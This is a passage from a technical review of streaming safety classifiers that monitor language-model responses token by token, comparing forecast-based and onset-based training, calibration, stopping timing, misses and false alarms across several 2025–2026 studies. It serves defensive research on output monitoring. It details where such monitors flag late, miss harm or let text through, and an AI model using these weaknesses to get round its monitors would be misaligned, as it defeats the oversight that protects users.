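Whatever the labels are meant to teach, the trained classifier can still flag a response too early. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares the first flags of two streaming classifiers with the points where people marked the onset of harm in 300 responses. Both the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream and the monitor built by Li and colleagues tended to flag responses before the marked onset, often near the start. The paper attributes this to overreaction to keywords. Sampling is unlikely to be the main cause, since Li and colleagues did not use it to make their labels. Part of the gap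 may arise because the annotators marked only tokens with explicitly harmful content. A flag on the opening words of a harmful sentence would therefore count as early in this test, but as correct in the one by Zhao and colleagues.

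## The view that a classifier should forecast harm

After sentence 4 of the pesticide answer, half of the possible continuations give the prohibited procedure. The onset label for this prefix is 0, the same as for sentence 1. The finished-response label is 1, but it would have been 0 if the model had generated a continuation without the procedure. Unlike either label, the forecast target of 0.5 reflects this uncertainty.

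### The case for an early warning

The main argument for forecasting is that a classifier trained on onset labels flags a response only after harmful text appears, when the user may already have read some of it. The best time to stop the pesticide answer is just before sentence 5, and a classifier can identify that point only if it scores sentence 4 higher than sentence 1. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". These words contain no instructions, so an onset classifier may score them as safe, while a forecasting classifier scores them high if the likely continuations are harmful.

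A probability also lets a provider tolerate more risk on some subjects than on others. Probably no provider would accept a 50% chance of a nerve agent recipe, but some may accept a 50% chance of a crude joke. Onset labels give both prefixes a 0 if the harm hasn't begun yet. Forecasting also avoids disagreements about where harm begins, because a judge only has to decide whether the completed response is harmful.

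The same reasoning applies to whole conversations. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. Its detector uses a language model's hidden states to predict how the conversation will develop. On three benchmarks, the detector's first alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful response. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately raised their first alarm after that response, on average. However, the detector also raised alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations.

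### Estimating the risk by sampling

Kavumba and colleagues call their forecasting classifier StreamGuard. They define the value of a prefix as the expected harm of its continuations:

$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim q}\big[J(x,\;y_{\le t}\oplus\tilde y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ is the prefix and $\tilde y$ is a continuation drawn from a distribution $q$. The judge $J$ scores the completed response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). If the judge outputs only 0 or 1, the value is the probability that it will classify the completed response as harmful.

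Nobody can compute this average exactly, because a prefix has too many possible continuations. Kavumba and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing some continuations at random and averaging their scores:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16}J\big(x,\;y_{\le t}\oplus\tilde y^{(m)}\big)$$

Four models, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion, each write four continuations of a prefix. The judge is the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard for full responses, in strict mode. If it flags 8 of the 16 continuations written after sentence 4, the target for that prefix is 0.5. StreamGuard is then trained to predict the target with cross-entropy loss. The last prefix is the complete response, so its target is the dataset's own label. Kavumba and colleagues sample continuations only for unsafe prompts, because their training data contains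 almost no harmful responses to safe ones.

All the sampling takes place before deployment. In use, StreamGuard reads each token once, like other streaming classifiers. On an H100 graphics processor, the 8-billion-parameter version takes 9.5 milliseconds per token and the 1-billion-parameter version takes 3.2, while Llama 3 8B takes 9.8 milliseconds to generate each token.

### One outcome or sixteen

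A finished-response label is also an estimate of a prefix's risk, based on a single continuation: the one in the dataset. Suppose the true risk is $p=0.3$. The label is then 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so it is right on average, but its variance is

$$p(1-p)=0.3\times0.7=0.21$$

The mean label from 16 independent continuations has the same expected value as a single label and a sixteenth of the variance, about 0.013. The standard deviation falls from 0.46 to 0.11.

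With unlimited responses from the same models, both targets would lead to the same best score, because that score depends only on the average target.

The lower variance matters because most prefixes in a real training set occur only once. A classifier that memorises finished-response labels scores such a prefix 0 or 1, while one that memorises the means scores it close to its true risk. A classifier trained on forecast targets therefore relies less on generalising from similar prefixes.

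Sampling can also reveal continuations that the dataset lacks. In the earlier set of 50 responses, every one that opened with "The" became harmful. If models asked to continue from "The" usually explain toxicity without giving a procedure, most of the 16 continuations are harmless and the target is low. Sampling makes this correction without requiring the developer to find harmless responses with the same opening.

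However, setting a target for every token of the pesticide answer takes 2,560 judgements, which a developer could instead use to label 2,560 separate responses. Kavumba and colleagues did not train a version of StreamGuard on finished-response labels, so their results do not show which use of the judgements is better.

### StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream compared

Kavumba and colleagues compare StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was trained on onset labels, and use its two-token stopping rule for both. The timing test uses the 813 harmful responses in which annotators marked the first harmful sentence. A stop counts as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence, and late if it comes after. The cutoff is the end of the sentence because harmful sentences often open with neutral words.

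The table compares the 8-billion-parameter versions, with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode. The false alarms are on harmless XSTest responses, which share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones.

| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average F1 on six response benchmarks | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| Stopped on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Stopped late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |
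| False alarms on XSTest | 4.5% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard catches more harmful responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream without raising more false alarms on XSTest, but the figures do not show that it stops them sooner. About 97% of StreamGuard's stops were on time, compared with 98% of Qwen3Guard-Stream's. StreamGuard's higher on-time rate across all harmful responses therefore comes from missing fewer of them.

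The timing test also gives forecasting little chance to help. In 91% of the responses, the marked sentence is the first one, so the classifier has no earlier sentence from which to predict the harm. The test scores a stop at the last word of the harmful sentence the same as a stop before its first word. Testing the main argument for forecasting would require many responses with a long harmless lead-in, like the pesticide answer, and a measure of how much harmful text the user had seen.

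The gain in F1 has other possible explanations. About half of it comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where StreamGuard scores 69.2 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 64.6. The judge that scored StreamGuard's training continuations reaches 70.5 on that benchmark, so StreamGuard may have benefited from learning the judge's standards. The two classifiers also differ in their base models and training data. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream has a higher average F1 than the larger version, at 81.0, which reduces StreamGuard's lead to 0.9 points.

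The targets seem reusable. Kavumba and colleagues built them with Llama 3's tokenizer, then attached them to the corresponding text to train Gemma and Qwen models. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged an F1 of 81.3 on responses, compared with 80.2 for the Llama model of that size. A Gemma model with 0.3 billion parameters did much worse and raised false alarms on 11.6% of the harmless XSTest responses.

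### Mean, maximum and minimum

Kavumba and colleagues also trained versions of StreamGuard with the minimum, median or maximum of the 16 scores as the target, instead of the mean.

| Target | Average response F1 | On time | Missed | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minimum | 80.9 | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Median | 81.2 | 90.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Mean | 81.9 | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
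| Maximum | 79.0 | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

With a yes-or-no judge, the maximum is 1 if at least one continuation is harmful. For a prefix with risk $p$, this happens with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$. Sentence 1 of the pesticide answer has a risk of only 0.10, but its maximum is 1 in 81% of cases, so a classifier trained on the maximum would learn to score it 0.81. The minimum is 1 only if all 16 continuations are harmful, which has probability $p^{16}$. A classifier trained on the minimum would therefore learn to score a prefix with a risk of 0.95 at only 0.44.

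StreamGuard's default threshold is 0.5. The best score under the maximum exceeds this threshold when the risk is above 4.2%, and the best score under the minimum does so when the risk is above 95.8%. Choosing the maximum or minimum is therefore much like keeping the mean and moving the threshold to 0.04 or 0.96. The mean is more flexible because a provider can move the threshold after training without sampling or training again.

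Developers can also skip most of the sampling. One version of StreamGuard trained on targets for only the first token and every eighth token after it, which reduces the continuations needed for the pesticide answer from 2,560 to about 320. It matched the main version's average F1 of 81.9 and stopped 93.1% of the harmful responses on time. A version with targets at every fourth token scored slightly lower, at 81.1, with about twice as many targets, so small differences between these schedules are probably noise.

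### Forecasts from the first ten tokens

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also averages over 16 continuations, but the model that wrote the prefix generates all of them. The target is therefore that model's own risk, whereas StreamGuard's target is the average risk over four models. The model samples each continuation at a temperature of 1.0, up to 512 tokens, and a judge called CalibEval gives each completed response a yes-or-no verdict. ProbGuard trains on prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens, with 3,000 harmful prompts.

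ProbGuard also has an unusual input, an average of the vectors for the 50 most likely tokens at each step, weighted by probability. If the next token is "I" with a probability of 51% and "Sure" with 49%, the text shows only the one the model chose, while the average reflects both. ProbGuard doesn't need the model's hidden states, but it does need the token probabilities, which an outside company may not be able to obtain.

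Huang and colleagues check the forecasts with two measures of calibration, which is how well scores match actual probabilities. For a score $s_i$ and a target $\hat V_i$, they are

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat V_i-s_i)^2,\qquad \text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar V_b-\bar s_b\big|$$

The Brier score is the average squared error. The expected calibration error (ECE) divides the scores into ten equal ranges and compares the average score $\bar s_b$ in each range with the average target $\bar V_b$, weighting each range by its share $n_b/n$ of the prefixes. If a classifier scores two prefixes at 0.3 and their targets are 0.1 and 0.5, the ECE is 0 because the average score equals the average target, but the Brier score is 0.04 because each score is off by 0.2.

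The main test covers three models and three datasets, using ten-token prefixes. ProbGuard's average Brier score is 0.029, against 0.142 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which has the best average of the 13 other methods. Their average ECEs are 0.037 and 0.131. ProbGuard has the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the lowest ECE in eight.

Much of this gap is expected, because Qwen3Guard-Stream learned to recognise harm that has already appeared. By its labels, a low score after ten harmless tokens is correct even when the risk is high. A fairer comparison is with a version of ProbGuard that used the chosen tokens as input instead of the probabilities. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, Qwen3Guard-Stream had a Brier score of 0.115, the token version 0.016 and the full ProbGuard 0.014. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on forecast targets, and only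 a little from the token probabilities. The comparison doesn't include a version trained on finished-response labels, which might also have forecast well.

Part of the remaining error comes from the targets. Huang and colleagues compared risk estimates from 16 continuations with estimates from 128 for the same model and dataset. The typical difference was 0.071, smaller than the 0.11 calculated above for a risk of 0.3, presumably because many prefixes had risks close to 0 or 1. Its square, 0.005, is about a third of ProbGuard's Brier score in this setting. Using 16 continuations instead of 128 moved 3.6% of the prefixes across the threshold, while using 64 moved 0.8%.

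Huang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on six kinds of jailbreak attack against Qwen3-8B, where it decided after ten tokens whether to stop each response. On average, 0.75% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 46% without a defence, 9.4% with Qwen3Guard-Stream and 2.4% with Llama Guard 3, the best of the other methods. But all the prompts in this test were harmful, so a system that stopped every response would have let no attacks succeed. The comparison includes no false-alarm rates, and because ProbGuard was trained only on harmful prompts, its behaviour in ordinary conversations is hard to predict.

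The calibration tests end at token 20, when the pesticide answer has just finished its first sentence. ProbGuard's results therefore support forecasting at the start of a response, where a refusal or an agreement to help often determines whether the rest will be harmful. They do not show whether a classifier can recognise, 60 tokens later, that a harmless explanation is about to turn into a procedure.

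### Errors that more sampling cannot remove

Taking more samples brings the target closer to the judge's average verdict, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the judge flags a share $a$ of harmful responses and a share $b$ of harmless ones. For a prefix with risk $p$, the target then averages

$$pa+(1-p)b$$

Huang and colleagues measured how often CalibEval and GPT-5 flag harmful and harmless responses in a dataset with existing labels. CalibEval flagged 94.4% of the harmful responses and 5.8% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5 flagged 99.6% and 41.4%. At these rates, a prefix with harmful text in 30% of its continuations would get an average target of 0.32 from CalibEval and 0.59 from GPT-5. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier that learned GPT-5's verdicts would stop this prefix even though 70% of its continuations are harmless, and sampling a thousand continuations would not correct the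 error. GPT-5 may apply a stricter standard than the people who labelled the dataset, but the forecast would still adopt that standard.

Advocates of forecasting can reply that judge models also supply many finished-response and onset labels. Averaging also limits the effect of an isolated mistake. One wrong verdict among 16 moves the target by about 0.06, whereas one wrong finished-response label mislabels every prefix of the response. But averaging doesn't correct systematic mistakes. A judge that flags any mention of poison will flag nearly all continuations of the pesticide answer.

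The choice of sampling models affects StreamGuard's performance. When Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama 3 8B to write continuations, StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of the harmful responses on time and missed 4.6%. With only Qwen2.5 7B, it stopped 85.9% on time and missed 7.8%. This may be because Qwen's continuations turned harmful less often, which would lower the targets.

The proposed remedy is to mix models. A four-model mixture reached an average F1 of 81.9, compared with 80.9 for Llama alone and 80.4 for Qwen alone. A two-model mixture reached 81.1, apparently with 32 continuations per prefix instead of 16, so a wider range of models may help more than additional samples.

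A mixture's target can still be wrong for every model in it. Suppose the risks after some prefix are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for the four models. The target is their average, 0.3, which is too high for two of them and too low for the other two. Sampling from the guarded model, as Huang and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but the provider then needs new continuations whenever it replaces the model, and perhaps when it changes the temperature. A provider that guards many models may prefer to use the mixture and set a separate threshold for each one.

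### Stopping text that does not exist yet

A forecasting classifier can cut users off because of text that the model has not written and might never write. If the scores are accurate and a provider stops every response that scores 0.5, half of the stopped responses would have been harmless, and none of them yet contains a harmful passage to justify the stop.

A high threshold reduces these mistakes. With a threshold of 0.95, at most one stopped response in twenty would have been harmless, if the scores are accurate. But the classifier would then not stop the pesticide answer until sentence 5, about when a good onset classifier would. Forecasting can give an early warning with few false alarms only if the risk is already high before any harm appears, as in the bomb example. The case for forecasting therefore depends heavily on how often real responses begin this way, which the StreamGuard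 and ProbGuard experiments do not measure.

Another reply is that classifiers without a forecast also stop harmless text. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "how to overdose", where a streaming classifier may stop at "overdose" even if the passage is about prevention. Their system uses a prediction to avoid such stops. When a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a token, a second copy with extra training summarizes the likely continuation, reasons about the full context and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

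Adding this check reduced the average rate of wrongly stopped responses on four benchmarks from 28.7% to 7.2% for GPT-4o, and from 20.9% to 9.4% for DeepSeek-R1. The share of successful attacks hardly changed, from 12.0% to 12.5% for GPT-4o and from 6.5% to 6.4% for DeepSeek-R1, so the check cancelled mostly mistaken stops. The experiment removed the prediction and the reasoning together, so it does not show how much the prediction contributed. Wang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the prediction's quality. The response also keeps streaming while the second model writes up to 1,024 tokens, so the user may read harmful text before the verdict arrives.

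Forecasting across turns is also difficult because the future depends on the user as well as the model. A detector that simulated only hostile follow-up messages could flag many harmless conversations. In uncertain cases, Yan and colleagues' detector therefore simulates eight futures with messages from known attacks and eight with harmless messages, each three turns long. It raises an alarm if the attack messages would increase the risk much more than the harmless ones. Yan and colleagues report that this comparison avoids the false alarms that come from simulating attacks alone. But a large difference mainly shows that an attack would work at this point in the conversation, not that the user is planning one.

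A provider might also prevent leakage without a forecast. With SentGuard's one-sentence buffer, a classifier trained on onset labels could recognise the procedure in sentence 5 before the user saw any of it. A harmless answer would continue past sentence 4. Forecasting has a clearer advantage when a service shows each token immediately.

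## How much accuracy is lost on fragments

A streaming classifier has to judge unfinished text. A classifier trained on full responses loses accuracy on fragments, and training on prefixes recovers some of that accuracy. A study that reports only the final score of a prefix-trained classifier measures neither the loss nor the recovery.

Results also depend on how a study counts mistakes, because the same difficulty with fragments can appear as misses under one method and as false alarms under another. One method cuts every response after the same share of its tokens and classifies the fragment once. A cut at 30% falls in sentence 3 of the pesticide answer, before any harm, so a classifier could easily miss that the response is harmful. The other method checks every prefix and counts the response as flagged if any check raises an alarm. The classifier then has until the end of sentence 8 to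 recognise the procedure, but every early check is another chance to stop a harmless response.

### FineHarm and its word labels

Li and colleagues measured both amounts on the same data, in a study released in June 2025 and presented at NeurIPS that year. Their dataset, FineHarm, has 29,082 prompt-response pairs, of which 12,837 are harmful. Many of the responses come from the public WildGuard collection. To get more harmful ones, Li and colleagues had an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B answer further prompts, then labelled the answers by a majority vote of three moderation tools.

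Li and colleagues then used a language model to split each response into sentences and label each sentence as harmful or harmless. They kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless response only if it had none. Within each harmful sentence, they used part-of-speech tags to label the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the remaining words as harmless, because they reasoned that words such as "of" and "the" reveal little about intent.

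In sentence 5 of the pesticide answer, "mix" and "solution" would get a 1 and "the" would get a 0. A word label describes only the current word, so unlike an onset label, it can switch between 0 and 1 many times in one response. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words are labelled harmful, and the harmful words are spread roughly evenly throughout.

Li and colleagues had first tried two other ways of finding harmful words. One compared the probabilities that an uncensored model and its safety-trained version gave each token, and labelled the tokens where the probabilities differed most. The other had GPT-4o-mini delete words until the response was harmless, and labelled the deleted words. Monitors with 1.5 billion parameters reached a macro F1 of 89.92 with the first method, 92.76 with the second and 97.91 with the method based on parts of speech.

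### How the monitor learns from words and responses

The Streaming Content Monitor is a Qwen2.5 language model with 0.5, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and two small scoring layers. One gives every token a score $p_t$. The other gives the finished response a single score $r$, which it computes from the last token's hidden state. The training loss combines three terms:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{tok}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{resp}}+\beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

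The first loss term is the cross-entropy between the token scores and the word labels, and the second is the cross-entropy between $r$ and the finished-response label. Both layers use the same hidden states, so the second term trains the model to represent the harmfulness of the whole response as well as of single words.

The logic term links the two layers. If the response is harmful, at least one of its tokens should be harmful too. With $m=\max_t p_t$ for the highest token score, the term is

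$$L_{\text{logic}}=-\log\big(1-r(1-m)\big)$$

The term penalises the model for judging a response harmful without flagging any of its tokens. If the model scores the response 0.9 but no token above 0.2, the term is 1.27. If it scores the response 0.1 and some token 0.9, the term is only 0.01, so the formula barely enforces Li and colleagues' other aim, that every token of a harmless response should score low.

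The experiments fit this reading. Li and colleagues report frequent false alarms with $\alpha=0$, when the token layer learns only from the logic term. When they instead removed the logic term from the 7-billion-parameter monitor, misses rose from 2.8% to 7.6% of harmful responses, while false alarms fell from 2.3% to 0.7% of harmless ones. Removing the term lowered macro F1 by 1.3 points for this monitor and by 5.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

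The response layer is no longer needed after training. The monitor scores each new token and stops the stream after the fourth flagged one.

### What prefixes cost, and what training recovers

For comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5 models and ModernBERT, a smaller model in the BERT family, as full-response classifiers on FineHarm. They tested each classifier on finished responses, then on every prefix. The table gives the macro F1.

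| Model | Finished responses | Same model on every prefix | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion | 96.44 | 93.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the full-response classifier scores 10.4 points lower on prefixes than on finished responses, and the monitor recovers 10.1 of those points. At 7 billion, the classifier drops 14.2 points on prefixes. The monitor scores 18.9 points higher than the classifier does on prefixes, which also puts it above the classifier's score on finished responses.

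Nearly all the lost accuracy comes from false alarms. The 7-billion-parameter classifier's recall on harmless responses (the share it lets finish) falls from 93.29% on finished text to 63.18% on prefixes, while its recall on harmful responses rises from 92.28% to 98.44%. In a test split of about 2,900 responses, that is roughly 490 more false alarms and 80 fewer misses. The 1.5-billion-parameter classifier shows the same pattern, with false alarms on 20.8% of harmless responses when it sees prefixes, compared with 1.9% on finished text. Only the smallest Qwen model also misses more harmful responses on prefixes than on finished text.

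Li and colleagues tuned the stopping rule for every classifier, and the two larger ones did best when they stopped a response only after ten tokens had scored above 0.9. The 7-billion-parameter classifier still stopped more than a third of the harmless responses, so a few stray scores cannot explain its false alarms.

FineHarm's composition suggests that the harmless responses the classifier stopped were mostly responses to harmful prompts. A rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would stop 98.8% of the harmful responses in the dataset and 37.5% of the harmless ones, for a macro F1 of 78.3. The classifier stopped 98.4% and 36.8%, for a macro F1 of 78.6. The match may be partly a coincidence, and it does not show that the classifier used the prompt. Li and colleagues describe its input only as the response, but refusals and cautious answers usually mention what the prompt asked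 for. A classifier trained on complete refusals may mistake the first half of one for the start of a harmful answer.

### Stopping at 18% of the response

The monitor stops harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. It stops about half of them within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%. The average harmful response in FineHarm has 416 words in 21 sentences, so 18% is about 75 words, or nearly four sentences.

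These positions show how much text the monitor needs, but not how much harmful text gets through, because Li and colleagues do not compare each stop with the first harmful sentence. A stop at 18% would come in sentence 2 of the pesticide answer, far ahead of the procedure, but after several steps in a response that opens with instructions. The comparison with human markings in *NExT-Guard* found that the monitor tends to stop before the harm begins, so it may be fast partly because it flags harmless openings.

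Li and colleagues also found that the monitor stops mostly at verbs and nouns. The training labels favour these words, so this is weak evidence that the monitor has learned which actions are harmful. In a more informative example, a response condemns poaching, then continues with "However" and introduces a guide to poaching. The monitor reacts to "However", although conjunctions are never labelled as harmful.

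### Why the gain may be smaller elsewhere

These scores all come from one test split, which Li and colleagues built the same way as the training data. Several features of FineHarm make it easier to classify than real traffic. The rule that a harmless response must have no harmful sentence apparently removed many borderline cases. The harmless set shrank from 29,564 responses to 16,245 during labelling, while the harmful set lost less than a tenth. Before this filtering, about two-fifths of the harmful responses came from the uncensored Llama model and none of the harmless ones did, so a classifier could score higher by recognising that model's style. Harmful responses are also nearly twice as long as harmless ones on average, which helps any rule that counts flagged tokens.

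The monitor does much worse on other data. *NExT-Guard* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version has an average F1 of 74.5 on harmful responses from three public benchmarks, compared with 97.2 on FineHarm. The change of benchmarks probably accounts for most of that drop, because the best full-response classifier in the same comparison reaches only 78.0.

The 7-billion-parameter comparison also has a weak baseline. On finished responses, the largest Qwen classifier scores 5.4 points below the one with 1.5 billion parameters and below even ModernBERT. More parameters should not make a classifier that much worse, so the largest model's fine-tuning probably went badly. The monitor's 18.9-point gain at this size therefore overstates the benefit of training on prefixes, and its lead over the classifier that reads finished responses is weak evidence about streaming. The results at 1.5 billion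 parameters are a better guide.

Even there, the baseline might have done better with a stricter stopping rule, because a threshold of 0.9 and a count of ten were the highest values Li and colleagues tried. The monitor also had word labels and two additional loss terms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on prefixes.

### One model trained with and without prefixes

Yu and colleagues trained one version of their sentence-level classifier, SentGuard, on finished responses alone and another on both finished responses and prefixes. On WildGuardTest, the version trained only on finished responses flagged 53.9% of harmful responses by the end of the first sentence, while the version also trained on prefixes flagged 83.5%. After four sentences, the figures were 70.8% and 92.6%. Adding prefixes to the training data also moved the average first flag from about the ninth sentence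 to between the second and third.

On StreamSafe, a test set that Yu and colleagues built from responses with written-out reasoning, the benefit came slightly later. Detection in the first sentence rose only from 49.9% to 54.6%, but detection within two sentences rose from 66.9% to 89.8%. The first sentence of a reasoning trace may often contain too little evidence for any training to help.

The improvement persists at later sentences, and Yu and colleagues argue from this that it is more than a lower threshold. But a lower threshold would also increase detection at every sentence, so their conclusion does not follow. The false-alarm rate of the version trained only on finished responses would settle the question, but the comparison does not include it. The version trained on prefixes flagged 4.5% of the safe responses in WildGuardTest, so it did not achieve its early detection by flagging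 everything.

In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream and its full-response counterpart, Qwen3Guard-Gen, on responses as they grew. They report false alarms for both models.

| Test set | Harmful, flagged in sentence 1: Gen | Stream | Safe, flagged at any point: Gen | Stream |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTails | 72.0% | 64.6% | 14.0% | 10.8% |
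| SafeRLHF | 89.8% | 76.5% | 20.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 87.2% | 74.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 64.1% | 33.8% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 35.2% | 25.7% | 45.4% | 12.6% |

The full-response classifier flags more harmful responses in the first sentence on every test set, but it also flags more safe ones. FineHarm shows the same pattern on different data. The clearest example is StreamSafe, where Qwen3Guard-Gen has an F1 of 95.3 on finished responses but stops 45.4% of safe responses when it checks every prefix. A reasoning model often restates and considers a dangerous request before declining it, so the classifier may classify that passage before the refusal appears.

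### One verdict after a fixed share of the text

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (October 2026) uses the single-verdict method on 41,944 responses that seven open models gave to about 6,000 prompts. Only 3.7% of the responses are harmful, far fewer than in FineHarm. The researchers fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with finished responses: Llama Guard, WildGuard, LAYA and two detectors originally built for suspicious prompts. They then tested each one on 0% to 100% of the response's tokens, in steps of 10%.

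Their main measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision at each level of recall as the threshold falls. The area is 1 if every harmful response scores higher than every harmless one. If the scores are random, it is close to the share of harmful responses, which is about 0.04 here. AUPRC measures how well a classifier ranks responses by risk, because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

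Given the first 30% of a response, the five classifiers reached about 85–95% of their AUPRC on full responses. Four of them had made most of that gain by 10%. Llama Guard, the best of the five, had an AUPRC of 0.05 on the prompt alone, about 0.78 at 30%, and 0.885 on the full response.

For the other four classifiers, these percentages overstate how much the first third of the response contributes, because the prompt alone already gives 55–72% of the full AUPRC. If a classifier goes from 71% with the prompt alone to 90% with the first third of the response, it has gained only about two-thirds of what the whole response adds. For Llama Guard, which gets almost nothing from the prompt, the same calculation gives 87%.

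Each classifier used a single threshold, chosen on full responses, for every prefix length. This can distort precision, recall and F1, but it does not affect AUPRC. Suppose that after 10% of the text, harmful responses score 0.4 and harmless ones 0.1, and that by the end the harmful ones have risen to 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 separates the two groups perfectly at the end but misses every harmful response at 10%, even though the classifier already scores them all above the harmless ones. A threshold of 0.25 would work at both points.

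The scores can also be too high. With no response to read, Llama Guard flags nearly every prompt at the threshold used for full responses, so its recall is high and its precision is close to zero. Even when the researchers tuned a threshold for the prompt alone, only 7% of Llama Guard's flags were correct. At longer prefixes, where the scores already rank responses well, a separate threshold for each length could recover accuracy without more training. The published F1 curves therefore understate what a classifier could achieve early in the response.

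A deployed monitor cannot use fixed shares such as 30%, because a response's full length is unknown until it ends. Testing on fixed shares may also give the classifier a clue it would lack in use. Longer responses produce longer fragments, so if harmful answers run longer than refusals, as they do in FineHarm, a fragment's length helps predict whether the full response will be harmful. The study also doesn't test a monitor that checks a response several times and can stop it at any check, so it doesn't measure how many harmless responses such a monitor would interrupt.

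### Full-response and streaming versions of Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard has one version that classifies full responses and another built for streaming. Kavumba and colleagues list response scores for both on six English benchmarks, using Qwen3Guard's strict mode. At 4 billion parameters, the full-response version averages an F1 of 83.6 and the streaming version averages 81.0.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes the difference to the streaming version's token-by-token design and its incomplete context. Scores on prompts can separate these explanations, because both versions receive the whole prompt before judging it. If the design caused the difference, the streaming version should also do worse on prompts. The table gives averages in strict mode, some of them calculated from individual benchmark scores.

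| Parameters | Responses: full-response version | Responses: streaming version | Prompts: full-response version | Prompts: streaming version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 81.3 | 78.8 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| 4 billion | 83.6 | 81.0 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| 8 billion | 83.6 | 80.4 | 86.2 | 86.7 |

The streaming versions lose 2.5 to 3.2 points on responses and nothing on English prompts, which suggests that the loss comes from fragments. At 4 billion parameters, the largest drop is on XSTest (from 92.7 to 88.5) and the smallest is on BeaverTails (from 86.6 to 86.0).

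However, part of the gap on responses may come from the design or the training labels, because the streaming versions also score lower on prompts, which they receive in full. They lose 0.2 to 1.8 points on English prompts if each benchmark uses whichever mode suits it better. On prompts in about 40 languages, they lose 10.4 points at the smallest size and 1.4 and 2.3 at the larger ones. Fragments and repeated checks together probably lower this family's scores by no more than about three points.

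Lenin and colleagues report an F1 of 83.6 for a streaming classifier on the same six benchmarks, so the gap is not the same for every streaming classifier.

*NExT-Guard* tests whether a full-response classifier can judge a response well while it is being generated, without any training on prefixes. The method uses the hidden states of the classifier Qwen3Guard-Gen rather than its final verdict. A sparse autoencoder converts each hidden state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active. The method selects the features that differ most between safe and unsafe examples, typically 32, and adds up their strengths at each token. It stops the response when the sum passes a threshold.

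The resulting average F1 on responses is 84.3, compared with 77.7 for the full-response classifier. All the improvement comes from SafeRLHF, where F1 rises from 63.2 to 88.8. No other classifier in the comparison exceeds 64 on that benchmark. The examples used to select features come from public safety benchmarks, so the method may have learned SafeRLHF's particular labelling standard. On the other two benchmarks, the method averages 2.9 points below the full-response classifier and 0.6 below Qwen3Guard-Stream. A full-response classifier's hidden states thus seem to contain most of what a streaming classifier needs, even when it classifies fragments poorly.

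### Missing text, mismatched training and repeated checks

Classifiers lose accuracy when they must judge a response early. Llama Guard's AUPRC is about 0.10 lower after 30% of the response than at the end, and part of that loss may come from its lack of training on fragments. A classifier that may wait loses almost no accuracy, because it eventually receives the whole response and can hold off on flagging an ambiguous opening until harm appears. The 1.5-billion-parameter monitor, which can wait, scores within 0.3 F1 points of the classifier that reads finished responses. However, waiting lets harmful text through, and F1 does not measure this.

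The 1.5-billion-parameter classifier loses ten points on prefixes, mostly because its training corrected only the score at the last token. Repeated scoring alone cannot explain the loss, because the monitor has just as many opportunities to raise a false alarm as the classifier but raises about a tenth as many false alarms.

The mismatch does much more damage when a classifier judges a response repeatedly as it is generated. In the October 2026 study, classifiers with the same kind of training kept most of their ranking ability when they judged a fragment only once. But when a verdict on any prefix can end the response, one misjudged passage is enough to stop a harmless answer.

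The Kelp ablation gives the best estimate of how much accuracy is lost from repeated checking alone. When training also shaped the earlier scores, letting any token trigger a stop lowered F1 on WildGuard by only two points. That is a small loss on a benchmark, but even the 7-billion-parameter monitor's false-alarm rate of 2.3% would be too high for most services. If one response in a thousand were harmful, the monitor would cut off about 23 harmless responses for each harmful one it caught.

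## Whether early flags come from the response or the prompt

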